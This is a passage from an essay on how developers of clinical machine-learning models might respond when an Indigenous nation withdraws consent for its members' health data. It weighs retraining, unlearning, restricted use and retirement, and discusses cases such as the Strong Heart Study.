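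To reduce the bias this caused, the researchers reweighted the remaining participants so that each of the three regions again counted for about a third of the study. Arizona had fallen from about 1,500 participants to about 470, so each of those 470 counted roughly three times as much as a participant elsewhere. This restores Arizona's share of the study, but researchers can't tell from the remaining data whether the community that left had different water or a different diet.

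Researchers have given different descriptions of what the community asked for. *The Relationship between Environmental Tobacco Smoke Exposure and Cardiovascular Disease* excludes 1,033 people whose tribe "withdrew its consent from publication". *The association of mannose binding lectin genotype and immune response* apparently refers to the same withdrawal, but reports that a tribe declined further participation. Banning publication, ending participation and withdrawing all consent would have very different consequences for a trained model, so the nation and the developer should put the exact request in writing.

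Neither Chen and colleagues nor Davoudi and colleagues tested the removal of a whole community. In Chen and colleagues' eICU shock experiment, the training data would have contained about 210 Native American stays out of 38,600. A random 5% forget set would include about 10 of them, leaving about 200 in the training data. If all the patients in those 210 stays withdrew, the developer would remove only 0.5% of the training data, but that would include all the data from Native American patients.

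Even a perfect unlearning method may leave a community with a model that works badly for its members, because it would produce the same model the developer would have made without their data. Suppose a model for diabetic eye disease detects 88% of cases among a nation's members, and 76% after the developer retrains it without their photographs. In a clinic that sees 50 cases a year, the retrained model would miss about six more people each year.

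| Option | What happens to the data's influence | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain without the community's data | It ends in the new version | The model may be less accurate for members |
| Stop using the model for members | It continues in the model that others use | Members lose the tool while others benefit from their data |
| Retire the model everywhere | It ends, if every copy is gone | Other patients lose the tool too |
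| Keep the model with the community's consent | It continues on agreed terms | Some members may object |

Retraining is the right default because it carries out the community's decision and leaves the model available to others. The community can then test the new version on its own records, without letting the developer train on them, and decide whether its clinics should use it. If accuracy has fallen too far, the clinics can return to the care they gave before adopting the model, such as having a specialist examine every photograph.

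Stopping a model's use only for the community's members is a poor response by itself, because the developer would keep selling a model trained on the community's data and only its contributors would lose access. This restriction makes sense as a temporary measure while the developer retrains the model, or as a safety measure afterwards.

The community may prefer to keep using the model for a time. A nation that objects to a new owner, for example, could let its own clinics use the existing version for a year while the developer stops selling it elsewhere. The agreement should have an end date, and the developer shouldn't use the threat of losing the tool to pressure the nation to stay.

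### Whether stopping future use is enough

Many biobanks and the European Health Data Space assume that withdrawal should affect only future uses of the data. This is reasonable because nobody expects a journal to recall every paper that used a participant's data, and the contribution of one record to a model trained on a million is usually too small to measure. Retraining also costs money that a public hospital might otherwise spend on patients. If the consent form explained that existing models would stay in use, the participant accepted that limit when she joined.

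A trained model is only partly comparable to a published paper. A paper reports a finding, whereas a model applies what it learned each time a hospital runs it, and may earn money each time. A nation may therefore see continued use of the model as continued use of its data. A rule that applies withdrawal only to future training also gives developers a reason to finish quickly, because one who finishes the day before a nation withdraws can keep the benefit indefinitely.

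The phrase "future use" is also unclear, because a company could delete a nation's records and then train its next model to imitate the old one. The new model would acquire part of what the old one learned from the records without being trained on them directly. A promise to stop future use should therefore rule out using the old model to train new ones.

How far the developer should go depends mainly on whether it had permission to use the data. If nobody with authority agreed to the use, or the developer went beyond what they agreed to, it should remove the data's influence on the model, and retire the model if it can't. Otherwise it would keep the benefit of taking the data. If the agreement was valid and clearly allowed the current version to stay in use, the developer can leave the data out of the next version. The agreement should then set a deadline for releasing that version, because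 without one the developer could keep using the current version indefinitely without breaking the agreement.

If the developer has already published the parameters, it should also stop distributing the model, replace it with a version trained without the data and tell known users why.

### Members who want their data to stay

A nation's withdrawal can override its members' own choices. People in the Strong Heart Study had given individual informed consent, but researchers still excluded all 1,033 participants from the tribe that withdrew. Some of them might have wanted to stay, perhaps because a parent had died of heart disease.

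The exclusion is easier to defend because the study depended on tribal approval from the beginning. Its review board consists of tribal representatives, who approve studies before they start and again before publication. A member who joined on those terms consented to a study that her tribe could leave. As with a refusal before collection, the nation's case is much weaker when a hospital recruited a member on its own for a model that never identifies her nation.

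If a nation withdraws but 70 of its 420 donors choose to stay in a genomic model, their genomes still reveal information about relatives who left. The 70 may also be younger or healthier than the rest, so a model that learned about the nation only from them could mislead the nation's doctors. The developer of a general genomic model should remove all 420 donors' data unless the nation agrees to let the 70 remain.

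The developer can still tell those members about studies that recruit individuals for a narrower purpose, and ask the nation whether the members may keep copies of their own genomes and health results. The nation might change its mind, as a patient can under the European opt-out, so before destroying any data the developer should ask whether the nation would rather hold it.
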